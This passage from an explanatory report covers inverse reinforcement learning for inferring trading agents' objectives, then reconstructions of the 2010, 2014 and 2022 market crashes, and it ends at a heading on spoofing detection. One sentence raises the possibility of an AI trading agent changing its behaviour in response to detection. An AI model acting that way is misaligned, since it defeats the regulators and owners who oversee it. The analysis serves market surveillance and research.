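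The transition probabilities came from the whole market over the observation period, as a 243-by-243 table for each action. The method therefore assumes that traders expect the market to follow these probabilities. An account with a better forecast than the market average may buy in states where the table makes buying look pointless, and the method will attribute this to a preference for buying. *Model-Free Inference of Investor Preferences* (Xu, 2026) uses a variant designed for unknown transition probabilities, but such a variant still needs some source of information about the market.

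### Two ways to choose a reward

Real accounts don't always take the same action in the same state. In one example state from the paper, the records contain seven different actions, and the most common made up only 26% of the total.

The linear method, which follows Ng and Russell, deals with this by keeping only the most common action in each state. It also gives each state a single reward, whatever the trader does there, so it produces a list of 243 numbers. Among the rewards that satisfy the inequality, it chooses the one under which the observed actions beat the next-best actions by the largest total margin, minus a penalty on large rewards that pushes most of the numbers to zero. It therefore rejects the zero reward whenever another reward achieves a margin that outweighs the penalty. The preference for large margins is there to make the problem solvable, but a trader could easily be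 close to indifferent between two actions.

The Gaussian-process method gives a separate reward to each combination of state and action. It works as follows:

1. Start by assuming that rewards are centred on zero and that similar states have similar rewards.
2. In each state, rank the most frequent action, or actions if there is a tie, above all the others.
3. Score each candidate reward function by how well it explains these rankings. The probability of a ranking is Φ(d/(√2σ)), where d is how much more the higher-ranked action is worth, σ is the noise level and Φ is the cumulative bell curve.
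4. Choose the reward function that best combines a good score with the starting assumptions.

Under a zero reward, d is always zero, so each ranking has a probability of 50%. A gap of √2σ raises this to 84%. Fitting the observed rankings therefore moves the estimate away from zero, while the similarity assumption provides estimates for states the account seldom visited. The calculation in step 4 is convex, so a search can't get stuck at a false peak.

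### Telling ten accounts apart

Yang and colleagues tested both methods on the ten accounts with the highest trading volume. On each of 20 trading days, they took four two-hour samples of each account's activity, two in the morning and two in the afternoon. This gave 80 samples per account, and they estimated a reward function from each sample.

They then trained a support vector machine to tell apart each pair of accounts, using 60 randomly chosen samples for training and the remaining 20 for testing. Over 100 repetitions per pair, average accuracy was 0.965 with the Gaussian-process rewards and 0.60 with the linear ones, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The linear rewards did no better than guessing on eight of the 45 pairs. With the Gaussian-process rewards, the lowest accuracy for any pair was 0.80.

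The 0.965 figure probably overstates how well the method would do on new data. The two morning samples share an hour of trading, and so do the two afternoon ones. Because the split was random, roughly three quarters of the test samples would have had their overlapping partner in the training set, so the classifier would already have seen half of the activity in them. The same overlap was present when the classifier used linear rewards, and it still did badly, so the overlap can't fully explain the high figure. Training on some days and testing on others would have shown how well the method does on new data.

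Choosing between two accounts is also much easier than identifying one among many. If each pairwise comparison had an independent 96.5% chance of being right, the method would pick the correct account out of ten only about 73% of the time, and a regulator may have thousands of accounts to consider.

More importantly, the test measures how recognisable a trader is. Nobody outside the firms knew the objectives behind the ten accounts, so the researchers had no true reward functions to compare with their estimates. Two market makers with the same objective and different software could be easy to tell apart. The estimated rewards might be wrong for both and still distinguish them well, if the errors were consistent.

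Yang and colleagues did not report a comparison with simpler data, which would have helped. The Gaussian-process rewards come from how often an account takes each action in each state. A classifier that used those frequencies directly might have done just as well, in which case inferring a reward would add nothing to recognition.

The researchers also tried to connect the rewards to trader types. From plots of daily volume and closing positions, they judged that three of the ten accounts were opportunistic traders and the rest were high-frequency traders. Grouping the accounts by their Gaussian-process rewards produced the same split, while grouping them by linear rewards missed one of the three opportunistic traders. In a second set of ten accounts, both groupings matched the researchers' judgement. This is useful evidence that the rewards capture something real about behaviour, but they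 were again tested against types that people had assigned by looking at volume and positions.

A reward function can still be useful as a signature, even if no one knows what the rewards mean. If a firm that has been banned from trading comes back under another name, a matching reward function could point investigators to the new account.

Estimated rewards are hard to interpret when the true rewards are unknown. In *Inferring agent objectives at different scales of a complex adaptive system*, Hendricks, Cobb and colleagues (2017) estimated rewards from a month of trading in 42 Johannesburg stocks, treating the whole market as the agent. They counted a rise in the average price as a decision to buy and a fall as a decision to sell. The estimated rewards differed between time scales of 5, 15, 30 and 60 minutes. They suggested reasons for particular differences, but acknowledged that plausible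 explanations are difficult without the ground truth.

### Traders whose objectives are known

Simulations can provide that ground truth. *Behavior based learning in identifying High Frequency Trading strategies* (Yang, Paddrik and colleagues, 2012) used the linear method on a simulated E-mini market and distinguished high-frequency traders from others with more than 90% accuracy. However, this was also a classification test. The researchers knew each simulated trader's type and checked whether the rewards could separate the types, not whether the rewards were correct.

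Roa-Vicens, Chtourou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Limit Order Book Dynamics*, came closer by giving a simulated trader a reward function of their own choosing. Their market was tiny. It had one price level on each side of the book, three other traders placing one order each per step, and episodes of at most five steps. The trader could hold up to five units in either direction. In one version, its reward was simply the number of orders it managed to match:

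matched = N − unmatched buy orders − unmatched sell orders

N is the number of other traders. In the second version, the trader also disliked holding inventory, and each additional match was worth less than the one before:

reward = 1 − exp(−α × (matched − β × size of inventory))

The numbers α and β set how cautious the trader is. Roa-Vicens and colleagues tried to recover each reward from between 512 and 16,384 recorded episodes, using three methods: one that assumed a linear reward, a Gaussian process, and a Bayesian neural network, which assigns probabilities to possible values of its parameters. All three did fairly well when the true reward was linear. With the curved reward, the Gaussian process and the neural network did significantly better than the linear method, and the neural network did best when it had many episodes.

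Roa-Vicens and colleagues scored each estimated reward by working out the best strategy for it and measuring how much true reward that strategy would earn compared with the trader's own. They knew the true reward, but did not compare the estimates with it directly because several different rewards could have produced the same behaviour. A small gap between the two strategies means that the estimate leads to good trading in that market, but the estimate may still describe the trader's objective incorrectly.

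Later that year, some of the same researchers moved to a more realistic market. In *Adversarial recovery of agent rewards from latent spaces of the limit order book*, Roa-Vicens, Wang and colleagues (2019) built a simulator from 60 days of order book data for Tencent shares in Hong Kong and trained three reinforcement learners to trade in it. These learners are AI trading agents in the full sense. The researchers recorded 100 runs of 1,000 decisions for each agent.

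They recovered the rewards with an adversarial method, in which two neural networks compete. One network produces imitation trades, and the other tries to distinguish them from the agent's real ones. The method turns the second network's verdicts into a reward estimate, which then guides the next round of imitation. For comparison, they ran a similar method that copies the behaviour without estimating a separate reward. They evaluated the resulting strategies on data from the following month:

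| How the agent was trained | Agent's average return | Strategy from the recovered reward | Strategy from direct imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage actor-critic | 5,047 | 2,433 (48%) | 1,563 (31%) |
| Double deep Q-network | 4,177 | 2,151 (51%) | 1,575 (38%) |
| Policy gradient | 1,483 | 1,268 (85%) | 1,029 (69%) |

Recovering a reward worked better than direct imitation for all three agents, which suggests that the estimated rewards captured something that carried over to new conditions. But for the two strongest agents, it failed to reproduce about half of the return. The method used 100,000 recorded decisions per agent and a full view of the information each agent acted on, which is more than a regulator would normally have.

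*Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that modern methods often avoid recovering an explicit reward. That makes sense for someone who wants to copy a successful trader, but a regulator who wants to know the trader's objective needs the reward itself.

The most convincing recovery of a known objective involves people. In *Inferring Heterogeneous Private Valuations from Offline Market Data*, Qian and Yu (2026) tried to work out what goods were worth to each participant from the bids recorded in more than 9,000 experimental markets. The organisers had told each participant this private value. A buyer who was told 100 and bought at 80 made a profit of 20.

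They first trained a model to simulate the other participants, using past bids and offers. Next, they trained a bidding agent in the simulated market to maximise its profit, adjusted for its attitude to risk, for any private value it might receive. Finally, they searched for the private values and attitude to risk that made the real bids most likely. Their method's average error was 22.6, compared with 56.6 for the next-best method.

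Qian and Yu's estimates of buyers' values depended heavily on the attitude to risk they assumed. A bid of 90 might come from a cautious buyer with a value of 100 who wants to be fairly sure of a deal, or from a buyer with a value of 200 who is willing to gamble. Qian and Yu systematically underestimated the values when they assumed that buyers were cautious, and got better results when they assumed that buyers liked risk.

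This directly tests whether a method can recover what traders want, and the method did well. But Qian and Yu already knew the form of the objective, which was to buy for less than the private value. They estimated the missing numbers, fitting a single attitude to risk to all the buyers together. An investigator studying an unknown trading agent usually doesn't know the form of its objective.

### Different rewards for the same behaviour

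An objective is identifiable if unlimited data would be enough to determine it. Reward functions generally aren't identifiable, so more data can't always solve this problem.

The clearest demonstration comes from reward shaping, a technique for speeding up training by adding extra rewards along the way. In 1999 Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved that one kind of addition never changes which strategy is best. Give each state a number, called its potential. Then, for every move, add:

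discount factor × potential of the new state − potential of the old state

In the earlier example of a trader that holds either one contract or none, suppose the potential is 10 for holding and 0 for not holding. With a discount factor of 0.9, buying gains 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and selling loses 10, because 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10. Continuing to hold loses 1, because 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and staying out changes nothing.

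| Move | Original reward | Addition | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy | 0 | +9 | 9 |
| Keep holding | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Sell | 1 | −10 | −9 |

The additions don't change which strategy is best, because their total present value depends only on whether the trader starts with a contract. A trader that starts without one, buys and then holds forever gains 9 at once and loses 1 in every later period, and those losses have a present value of 9. If it buys and sells one period later, it gains 9 and then loses 10, which has a present value of 10 × 0.9 = 9. The total is zero for any strategy if the trader starts without a contract, and −10 for any strategy if it starts with one.

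The two reward functions still suggest quite different motives. The original describes a trader that wants to own the contract, while the new one describes a trader that is rewarded only for buying, doesn't care about owning the contract afterwards, and strongly dislikes selling. An investigator might take the first for an investor and the second for someone trying to support the price. Both reward functions lead to the same orders, so no record of this trader's behaviour could show which description is right.

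*Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2026) applies this technique to a market-making agent. The agent learns to maximise trading revenue while controlling its inventory, and potential-based rewards help it learn faster without changing the optimal strategy. An investigator who took these extra rewards at face value could misread such an agent's objective, even with access to the training code.

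Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a common refinement, solves only part of the problem. It assumes that traders choose better actions more often, but not always. In the standard version, an action worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. This assumption rules out a reward of zero for any trader that clearly favors some actions, because with a zero reward it would choose all actions equally often. But shaping changes the value of every action in a given state by the same amount, so the odds between them stay the same, and the method still can't distinguish the two rewards in the table.

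Both rewards predict the same trades, so a regulator who only wants to know how the agent would behave in a different market can use either one. The ambiguity is a serious problem when someone treats the reward as an explanation of why the agent traded.

### Traders that make mistakes

So far we have assumed that the trader is perfectly competent. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They treated behaviour as the result of two unknowns, an agent's goal and how it turns that goal into actions, and showed that many combinations of the two produce the same behaviour. For example, an agent that pursues a goal perfectly behaves just like one that has the opposite goal and always picks the worst action for that goal. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't reliably help, because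 some absurd combinations are about as simple as the sensible one.

For example, suppose an account repeatedly buys a token at $1.00 and sells it at $0.90. The trader may be a badly designed agent that is trying to make a profit, or a competent agent whose owner wants to move money to the account on the other side of the trades. The losing trades fit both explanations, so an investigator also needs evidence about the agent's competence or about who owns the other account.

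Economists have a way to ask an earlier question, which is whether a set of choices fits any sensible objective at all. Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 how to test whether purchases are consistent with some utility function, a score for each combination of goods in which more is always better. The test looks for contradictions like this one:

| | Price of A | Price of B | Bought | Cost | Cost of the other day's purchase |
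|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 5 of B | $10 | $5 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 5 of A | $10 | $5 |

On Monday the buyer chose five of B when five of A would have cost half as much, so it must prefer five of B. On Tuesday it chose five of A when five of B would have cost half as much, so it must prefer five of A. No fixed utility function of this kind can explain both days. By Afriat's theorem, a suitable utility function exists if the data contain no such contradiction, whether between two days or through a longer chain of choices over many days.

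Requiring that the buyer prefer more to less rules out indifference to everything, the trivial solution that Ng and Russell's inequality allows. But passing the test shows only that at least one utility function fits the buyer's choices, and usually many do. If prices barely move, almost any behaviour will pass.

Failing the test is also hard to interpret in financial markets. The buyer in the table bought whichever asset was more expensive each day. A momentum trader, who expects rising prices to keep rising, might do the same for profit. Afriat's test suits grocery shoppers better, because they want the goods themselves and don't find them more attractive at a higher price.

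Agents that are still learning cause a different difficulty, because their behaviour isn't yet the best way to earn their reward, even when the reward function is clear. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained agents on hourly cryptocurrency prices with several known rewards. One of these rewarded risk-adjusted returns and penalised volatility and frequent trading. On a token called AAVE, an agent trained on this reward with one standard algorithm traded actively, while an agent trained on the same reward with a different algorithm learned to hold nothing.

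Aldridge and colleagues regard the second result as a failure of training under a strong volatility penalty, not as rational behaviour. They trained each configuration only once in this pilot, so another run might have turned out differently. But an investigator who saw only the two accounts and assumed both were optimal would conclude that their objectives were very different.

*When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) studies a widely used training algorithm in a broker-trader game with an exact solution. Games like this could be good for testing inverse methods, because researchers can measure how far a learner is from optimal before they try to infer its reward.

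Many learning agents explore by sometimes choosing an action at random to see what happens. This makes their objectives even harder to estimate. Maximum-entropy methods assume that an agent makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. An agent that explores at random makes both equally often, so these methods will underestimate how much it dislikes the serious ones.

A modest response is to treat the estimated reward function as a compact summary of how an account behaves, rather than as something inside the trader. *Market Self-Learning of Signals, Impact and Optimal Trading* (2018) points out that traders don't necessarily think in terms of a utility function and may not know their own aversion to risk. It therefore describes its estimates as "implied" parameters, like the implied volatility that option traders calculate from option prices. This use of the method is defensible and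 good enough for comparing or simulating accounts, but it doesn't support the claim to have found the trader's objective.

### Narrowing the possibilities

Researchers have three main ways to reduce the ambiguity, and each replaces missing evidence with an assumption or with better data.

One way to narrow down the possible rewards is to consider only a limited family of them. Goktas and colleagues do this by giving each player's payoff function a fixed form with a few unknown numbers, and Qian and Yu's success depended on the same approach. An investigator could write down a reward for earning the spread, one for completing a purchase cheaply and one for pushing up the price, and then see which best predicts an account's orders. This rules out the zero reward and most shaped rewards because they aren't among the candidates.

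The weakness is that the true objective may not be on the list either, and the calculation will still rank one candidate first. If an account is hedging a position in another market, "completing a purchase" might fit best and still be wrong. Investigators should check how well the best-fitting reward predicts orders held back from the analysis, and be prepared to reject every candidate. Even a correct reward may not settle the objective. Aldridge and colleagues model a manipulator by giving it a reward bonus for turnover, as a simple stand-in for wash trading and front-running (trading ahead of someone else's order). But a legitimate market maker that receives an exchange rebate for every trade would also have a reason to seek turnover.

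Observing the same agent under different market conditions is more promising, because objectives that lead to the same orders in a calm market can lead to different orders in other conditions. Suppose an agent is buying steadily. If its objective is to complete a purchase cheaply, it should slow down when there are few sell orders in the book, because its own buying would then push up the price. If its objective is to push up the price, it should buy most heavily at those times. A month of data that includes both busy and thin markets can therefore distinguish objectives that look the same in a quiet week.

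Varied conditions don't remove every ambiguity. The additions of 9, −10 and −1 cancel out however prices move, so the two rewards in the shaping example would remain indistinguishable. The approach also assumes that the agent's objective stays the same throughout, which is risky if the owner can rewrite the agent's instructions or if the agent changes its behaviour in response to detection.

The basic method also treats other traders as part of an environment with fixed transition probabilities. Real traders respond to each other, so a market maker may widen its quotes because it expects a large seller, not because it has become more averse to risk. Multi-agent methods account for this by estimating all the traders' objectives together. They look for payoffs that would make the traders' strategies an equilibrium, where no trader could do better by changing only its own strategy.

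Goktas and colleagues developed efficient algorithms for this, which predicted prices in Spanish electricity markets better than a standard forecasting method. Liao, Zhu and colleagues showed that rewards can be identified in certain two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, if the players choose better actions more often according to a specific rule and the rewards have a linear form.

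A futures market has thousands of participants, and many trades benefit both sides, as when a pension fund hedges its shares with a dealer who earns the spread. The equilibrium assumption is also more demanding than the original one, because it requires every trader to respond well to all the others at once. It is least believable when prices are falling quickly and traders are withdrawing their orders or selling at almost any price.

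## Reconstructing who did what in a flash crash

A flash crash is a steep fall in prices that reverses within minutes, usually without any news to explain it. Investigators have to establish the sequence of orders and trades, work out which of them made the price fall, and then find out what the traders responsible were trying to do. The order record is very good for establishing the sequence but much less good for determining cause or intent.

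The crash of 6 May 2010 is the best-studied case. Researchers agree on most of the sequence and still disagree about the cause.

### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The E-mini fell 5.1% in about 13 minutes that afternoon and then rose 6.4% in the next 23. The staffs of the CFTC and the SEC published a joint account of the day, which Kirilenko and colleagues quote at length. Its main events, in US Eastern Time, were these:

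| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund group starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders in the book are down to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the morning's level, and the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and prices soon start to recover |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is back near its level before the fall |

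The prices of individual shares moved even more strangely. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) gives the example of Accenture, which fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and was back at $39.51 by 2:50.

The CFTC's half of the investigation was easier because all E-mini trading happens on one exchange, so the agency had a record of every trade with the buyer's and seller's account numbers. Shares traded on many venues, and the Consolidated Audit Trail did not exist yet.

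The two staffs issued preliminary findings twelve days after the crash (CFTC, 2010). Compliance Week reported that the findings ran to 151 pages, and that the staffs had found no evidence of a mistyped order, hacking or terrorism and had six working hypotheses. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reported that about 250 firms had traded the E-mini between 2 and 3 p.m., and that the staffs were looking hardest at the ten with the largest positions on each side. One firm stood out because it sold but did not buy between 2:32 and 2:51.

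The final report, dated 30 September, came almost five months after the crash and attributed it mainly to one seller, a mutual fund group later identified as Waddell & Reed. The group's program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

A rule like that can make the program sell faster when other traders resell the contracts it has sold. If 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If the buyers quickly resell what they bought, and the next buyers do the same, volume might reach 50,000 contracts a minute. The program would then sell 4,500 a minute, even though nobody new wants to hold the contracts. On the day of the crash, the program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause.

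An analyst could have estimated the 9% from the seller's fills, because total volume is public. But the staffs could not have learned from the E-mini record that the group was hedging. They also needed interviews to find out why many automated traders' quotes had vanished from the stock market. Firms told the staffs that their systems had paused because prices had moved so far that the data might be wrong.

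### What each type of trader did

Kirilenko and colleagues analyzed the fall and the recovery separately, using their six trader types. The table shows net purchases in contracts. The figure for opportunistic traders is their purchases minus their sales. The last row is the remainder that brings the total to zero, since every contract bought is also sold.

| Trader type | Prices falling (13 minutes) | Prices rising (23 minutes) |
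|---|---|---|
| Fundamental sellers | −83,599 | −110,177 |
| Fundamental buyers | +49,665 | +110,369 |
| Opportunistic traders | +31,446 | +3,909 |
| High-frequency traders, market makers and small traders | +2,488 | −4,101 |

Fundamental sellers sold more contracts in total while the price was rising than while it was falling. Their net selling slowed from roughly 6,200 contracts a minute during the fall to 4,900 during the rise, but that was still far more than on the previous days. Fundamental buyers increased their buying from about 3,700 contracts a minute to 4,900. So the crash seems to have had as much to do with a lack of buyers as with heavy selling.

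Near the bottom, fundamental sellers were selling 10,000 to 20,000 contracts a minute, faster than the averages suggest. Their gross sales during the fall were 94,101 contracts, and most of it came from sellers other than the mutual fund group, whose 35,000 contracts were a little over a third of the total.

High-frequency traders bought about 3,000 contracts in the first ten minutes and then began to sell aggressively. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, while their combined position changed by only 200. Kirilenko and colleagues call this "hot potato" trading, because the traders were quickly passing the same contracts to one another. Such volume would also make a 9% rule sell faster.

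Kirilenko and colleagues report in the published version of their paper that high-frequency traders as a group never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and market makers never held more than 1,500. During the fall, fundamental sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought, which was far more than these intermediaries would absorb. Opportunistic traders took most of the difference, and Kirilenko and colleagues think many of them were selling shares at the same time to profit from the price gap between futures and shares. This is plausible but can't be confirmed from the futures record, which doesn't include share trades.

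To find out whether high-frequency traders had started the crash, Kirilenko and colleagues measured how each group's position changed from second to second as prices moved. On the three days before the crash, high-frequency traders bought about 32 more contracts in a second when the price rose one tick than in a second when it did not change. Market makers bought about 14 fewer when the price rose. While prices were crashing, the market makers' pattern changed significantly, but the high-frequency traders' pattern did not.

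In their 2014 draft, the researchers conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. They base this on how these traders behave just before any price change. On the three ordinary days, high-frequency traders made 34% of all purchases that took waiting sell orders. Their share was 58% for the last 100 contracts bought before the price rose a tick, and only 15% for the first 100 afterwards. High-frequency traders were buying the last contracts offered at the old price before slower traders could.

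Suppose buy orders for only 100 contracts remain at 1,000.00 and selling continues. Fast traders sell to those last buyers and immediately offer to buy 100 contracts at 999.75. If someone sells to them at that price, they make one tick on each contract, or $1,250 in all. In a calm market, this makes the price change a few milliseconds sooner. According to the 2014 draft, when prices are falling it makes market making more costly and drives away market makers who might have slowed the fall.

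The 2017 version's abstract makes only the narrower claim that the trading pattern did not change. The data support this claim most directly, but it doesn't clear the high-frequency traders, because the same trading rule can be harmless on Wednesday and do damage on Thursday if the rest of the market is different. The researchers could not measure the cost to market makers because the CFTC had by then closed academic access to the data, and they warn that other researchers are unlikely ever to validate their results independently.

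### Order-flow toxicity

A second explanation is that market makers stopped buying. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010) argue in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’* that orders had become "toxic", meaning that market makers were too often trading with people who knew more than they did. Market makers in that position lose money and eventually leave, so the next large seller finds few buyers.

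Their measure is called VPIN, for volume-synchronized probability of informed trading. An analyst calculates it in three steps:

1. Divide trading into buckets of equal volume rather than equal time, so that a busy minute fills many buckets.
2. Estimate how much of each bucket came from buyers and how much from sellers. In the method that Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2012) set out in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World*, the buyers' share of each short interval is Φ(Δp/σ), where Δp is the price change, σ is the typical size of such changes and Φ is the cumulative bell curve.
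3. Take the difference between buying and selling as a share of the bucket, ignoring its sign, and average it over recent buckets.

If the price doesn't move, the formula counts half the volume as buying and half as selling, so the imbalance is zero. If the price falls by one σ, the formula counts 16% as buying and 84% as selling, so the imbalance is 0.68. Easley and colleagues reported that VPIN rose in the hours and days before the crash, and proposed a contract on VPIN that market makers could use to manage the risk.

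Andersen and Bondarenko, in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, found almost the opposite. In their calculations, VPIN reached its record high after the crash and predicted short-term volatility poorly. They attributed most of its apparent predictive power to a mechanical link with trading intensity. Easley and colleagues replied in *VPIN and the Flash Crash: A Rejoinder* (2014) that Andersen and Bondarenko had attacked a method Easley's group does not advocate and conclusions it had not drawn.

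The two sides disagree about whether the measure peaked before or after the crash, and the answer depends on how the analyst sorts trades into buying and selling. In the formula above, a fall in price raises the imbalance whether or not any trader was informed, so a high reading is weak evidence of informed trading.

VPIN also uses no account numbers, so it could not have identified a seller. At best, it could have served as a warning that the market was fragile that afternoon. This doesn't really conflict with the official explanation, since a large sale does more damage in a market that is already fragile.

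### Broken links between markets

The E-mini futures contract and SPY, an exchange-traded fund, both track the S&P 500. If the E-mini gets cheaper than SPY, arbitrageurs buy E-minis and sell SPY, so someone selling futures in Chicago is in effect also selling to buyers of the fund elsewhere. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, argue that this arbitrage broke down, leaving the large seller with only the buyers in the E-mini market.

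*Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017) describes unusually large price gaps between venues some seconds before the crash, both for the S&P 500 products and for the 31 shares that crashed most heavily. 3M's price on the BATS exchange, for example, moved well away from its price elsewhere just before the steep fall. In *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, published by INSEAD Knowledge, Yueshen adds that the shares whose prices diverged between venues first were also the first to crash.

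In this account the mutual fund group looks more like a victim. It sold most of its contracts after the breakdown, when the E-mini was at one point more than 1% cheaper than SPY. Yueshen estimates that this cost the group between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or 2.4% to 5.6% of the value of the whole sale.

Menkveld and Yueshen could make that estimate because they had the seller's own trade data. Even so, basic facts about its orders were in dispute. The data firm Nanex concluded that the seller never sent an order that would trade immediately, while Menkveld and Yueshen found that half its sell orders were market orders, which do trade immediately. This matters because a seller who waits for buyers puts much less direct pressure on the price.

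Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive", which seems right, because prices drifting apart might cause a crash or be an early symptom of whatever is causing it. Arbitrageurs may stop trading because prices have become too erratic to trust. In that case, the turmoil breaks the link between the prices, which then makes the turmoil worse.

Aldrich and colleagues found a possible reason for such distrust. Reports of SPY trades were reaching the public record later and later, and the delays began at almost the same time as the crash. When the delays reached 90 seconds, the rules at the time required a label marking the trades as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Stale prices may have frightened traders away and the labels may have brought them back, or heavy trading may have made firms slow to report.

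The labels appeared shortly after the five-second pause that is usually credited with the recovery. Because the two possible causes came so close together and there is only one crash to study, timing alone can't separate their effects. Aldrich and colleagues describe their idea as preliminary.

### Navinder Sarao's cancelled orders

In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. They alleged that he used a program to place several large sell orders at once, a few ticks above the best price, and to move them whenever the market moved so that they wouldn't be filled. By the government's account, he ran it for more than two hours on 6 May 2010 and switched it off at about 2:40, a few minutes before the low.

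Kirilenko and colleagues could not have seen this in their data, which left out unfilled orders. Aldrich and colleagues note that the official report included summary figures on the order book, but say these did not accurately show the imbalance that prosecutors later described.

The government's experts argued that large imbalances between buy and sell orders significantly affect later prices, even when the orders are some way from the market price. Aldrich and colleagues tested this using every change to the ten best price levels on each side of the order book. In the hour before the crash, sell orders had piled up only deep in the book, which fits the allegations. But when the researchers compared deep imbalances with later price movements on a range of days, they found little or no relationship, and any statistically detectable effects were tiny.

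This is decent evidence that Sarao's orders did not push the price down much. It is weaker evidence about the crash itself, because an average over sample days may miss an effect that occurs only in a market under extreme stress. Aldrich and colleagues concede that some programs could have been watching for deep imbalances, and that the programs' reaction could have driven other traders out. Nobody can disprove this after the event, but Aldrich and colleagues still think it much more likely that an unsettled market and the mutual fund group's sale were enough to cause the crash.

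Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016. The plea established that he had meant to cancel his orders and mislead people, but left open whether he had caused the crash. Aldrich and colleagues argue that even if he did cause it, he could not have foreseen it. A trader can have unlawful intent without having caused the damage that drew investigators' attention, and the mutual fund group may well have caused a great deal of damage without doing anything illegal.

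### US Treasuries on 15 October 2014

A similar event occurred in US government bonds four years later. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., the yield on the ten-year Treasury note fell by 16 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) and then went back up. Bond prices move in the opposite direction to yields, so the price suddenly rose and then suddenly fell. Weak retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, but no news arrived in those twelve minutes.

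Five US authorities published a joint report in July 2015. Unlike the investigators of 2010, they knew which firms were behind the trades. As Kirilenko and colleagues point out, the report sorted accounts by the kind of organisation that owned them, so the authorities did not have to guess a trader's business from its volume and closing position. They could separate bank dealers, for example, from principal trading firms, which trade with their own money and mostly use fast automated methods.

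The authorities could then describe in detail how the market had changed. The orders waiting in the book had shrunk before the sharpest moves. Dealers pulled back, while principal trading firms kept trading and made up a larger share of the volume. But the report identified no single cause and no counterpart to the 75,000-contract sale.

The paper also reports trades in which the same firm was both buyer and seller. These can be wash trading, but they also happen by accident when a firm runs several programs independently. The trade looks the same in either case, even to someone who knows the firm's name, so an investigator would have to look at how the firm had set up its programs.

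There may have been no culprit, though some people found that conclusion unsatisfying. If many traders each reduce their orders a little for sensible reasons, the market can become fragile even though none of them did anything unusual. Investigators who must name a cause will tend to settle on the largest account.

### Citigroup's sale on 2 May 2022

Shares across Europe dropped suddenly on the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, and the Swedish market fell especially hard. Nasdaq, which runs the Stockholm exchange, soon ruled out a fault in its own systems and attributed the move to a very large transaction by one market participant, conclusions an exchange can reach from its own records.

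Someone with only those records might have guessed that a fund was liquidating in a panic, an investor was cutting its exposure to Europe, or a manipulator was trying to push prices down. Any of these would produce heavy selling in many shares at once.

The real explanation was a typing error. UK regulators reported in May 2024 that a trader at Citigroup in London had meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but entered 58 million in the field for the number of units instead of the value, which created a basket worth $444 billion. The order screen produced 711 warnings in a pop-up, which the trader could dismiss without scrolling down to read them all.

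Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the basket. The other $189 billion went to a program designed to sell it in pieces over the rest of the day, and the program sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. Regulators fined the firm about £62 million for weaknesses in its controls.

The program that sent these orders worked as designed. An analyst who studied the orders, or even the program's code, would have found an ordinary rule for selling a large quantity gradually, and might reasonably have inferred that the objective was to complete a sale worth $189 billion. That was in a sense the program's objective, but nobody at Citigroup wanted that sale, and the only evidence of what the trader intended was inside the firm.

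### From sequence to cause to purpose

| Case | Sequence | Cause | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual fund group, 2010 | Clear from trades with account numbers | Disputed | A hedge, which the E-mini record does not show |
| Sarao, 2010 | Clear only from records that include cancelled orders | Disputed, and his part was probably small | Settled by his guilty plea |
| Treasuries, 2014 | Clear from trades with firms' names | No single cause | No single trader whose purpose would explain it |
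| Citigroup, 2022 | Clear from exchange records | One very large sale, itself the result of an error | Known from the firm's records |

The gap in the third column is the hardest to fill with better records. A claim that a seller caused a crash means that the crash would not have happened without that seller, and even a perfect record shows only what did happen. Aldrich and colleagues point out that analysts of the 2010 crash lacked the specifications of the trading programs and could not reproduce the human traders' behavior either.

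The researchers instead built a simulation in which the chance of a crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who take existing orders to slower, fundamental traders. Large sales like those described in the official report could cause a crash in the simulation without any bad news. This shows that the official explanation could be true, but the researchers acknowledge that other models might fit the same data. Replaying the market with the real trading programs but without the large seller would provide far stronger evidence, but this would require the firms' code and settings as well as their orders.

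## Detecting spoofing from orders and cancellations

A spoofing cycle can end in less than a second and leave prices almost unchanged, so a surveillance team has to search the whole order record for it, whereas investigators of a crash know which minutes to examine. The main evidence is cancelled orders, but nearly everyone in a modern market cancels orders.

### One cycle in Brent crude futures

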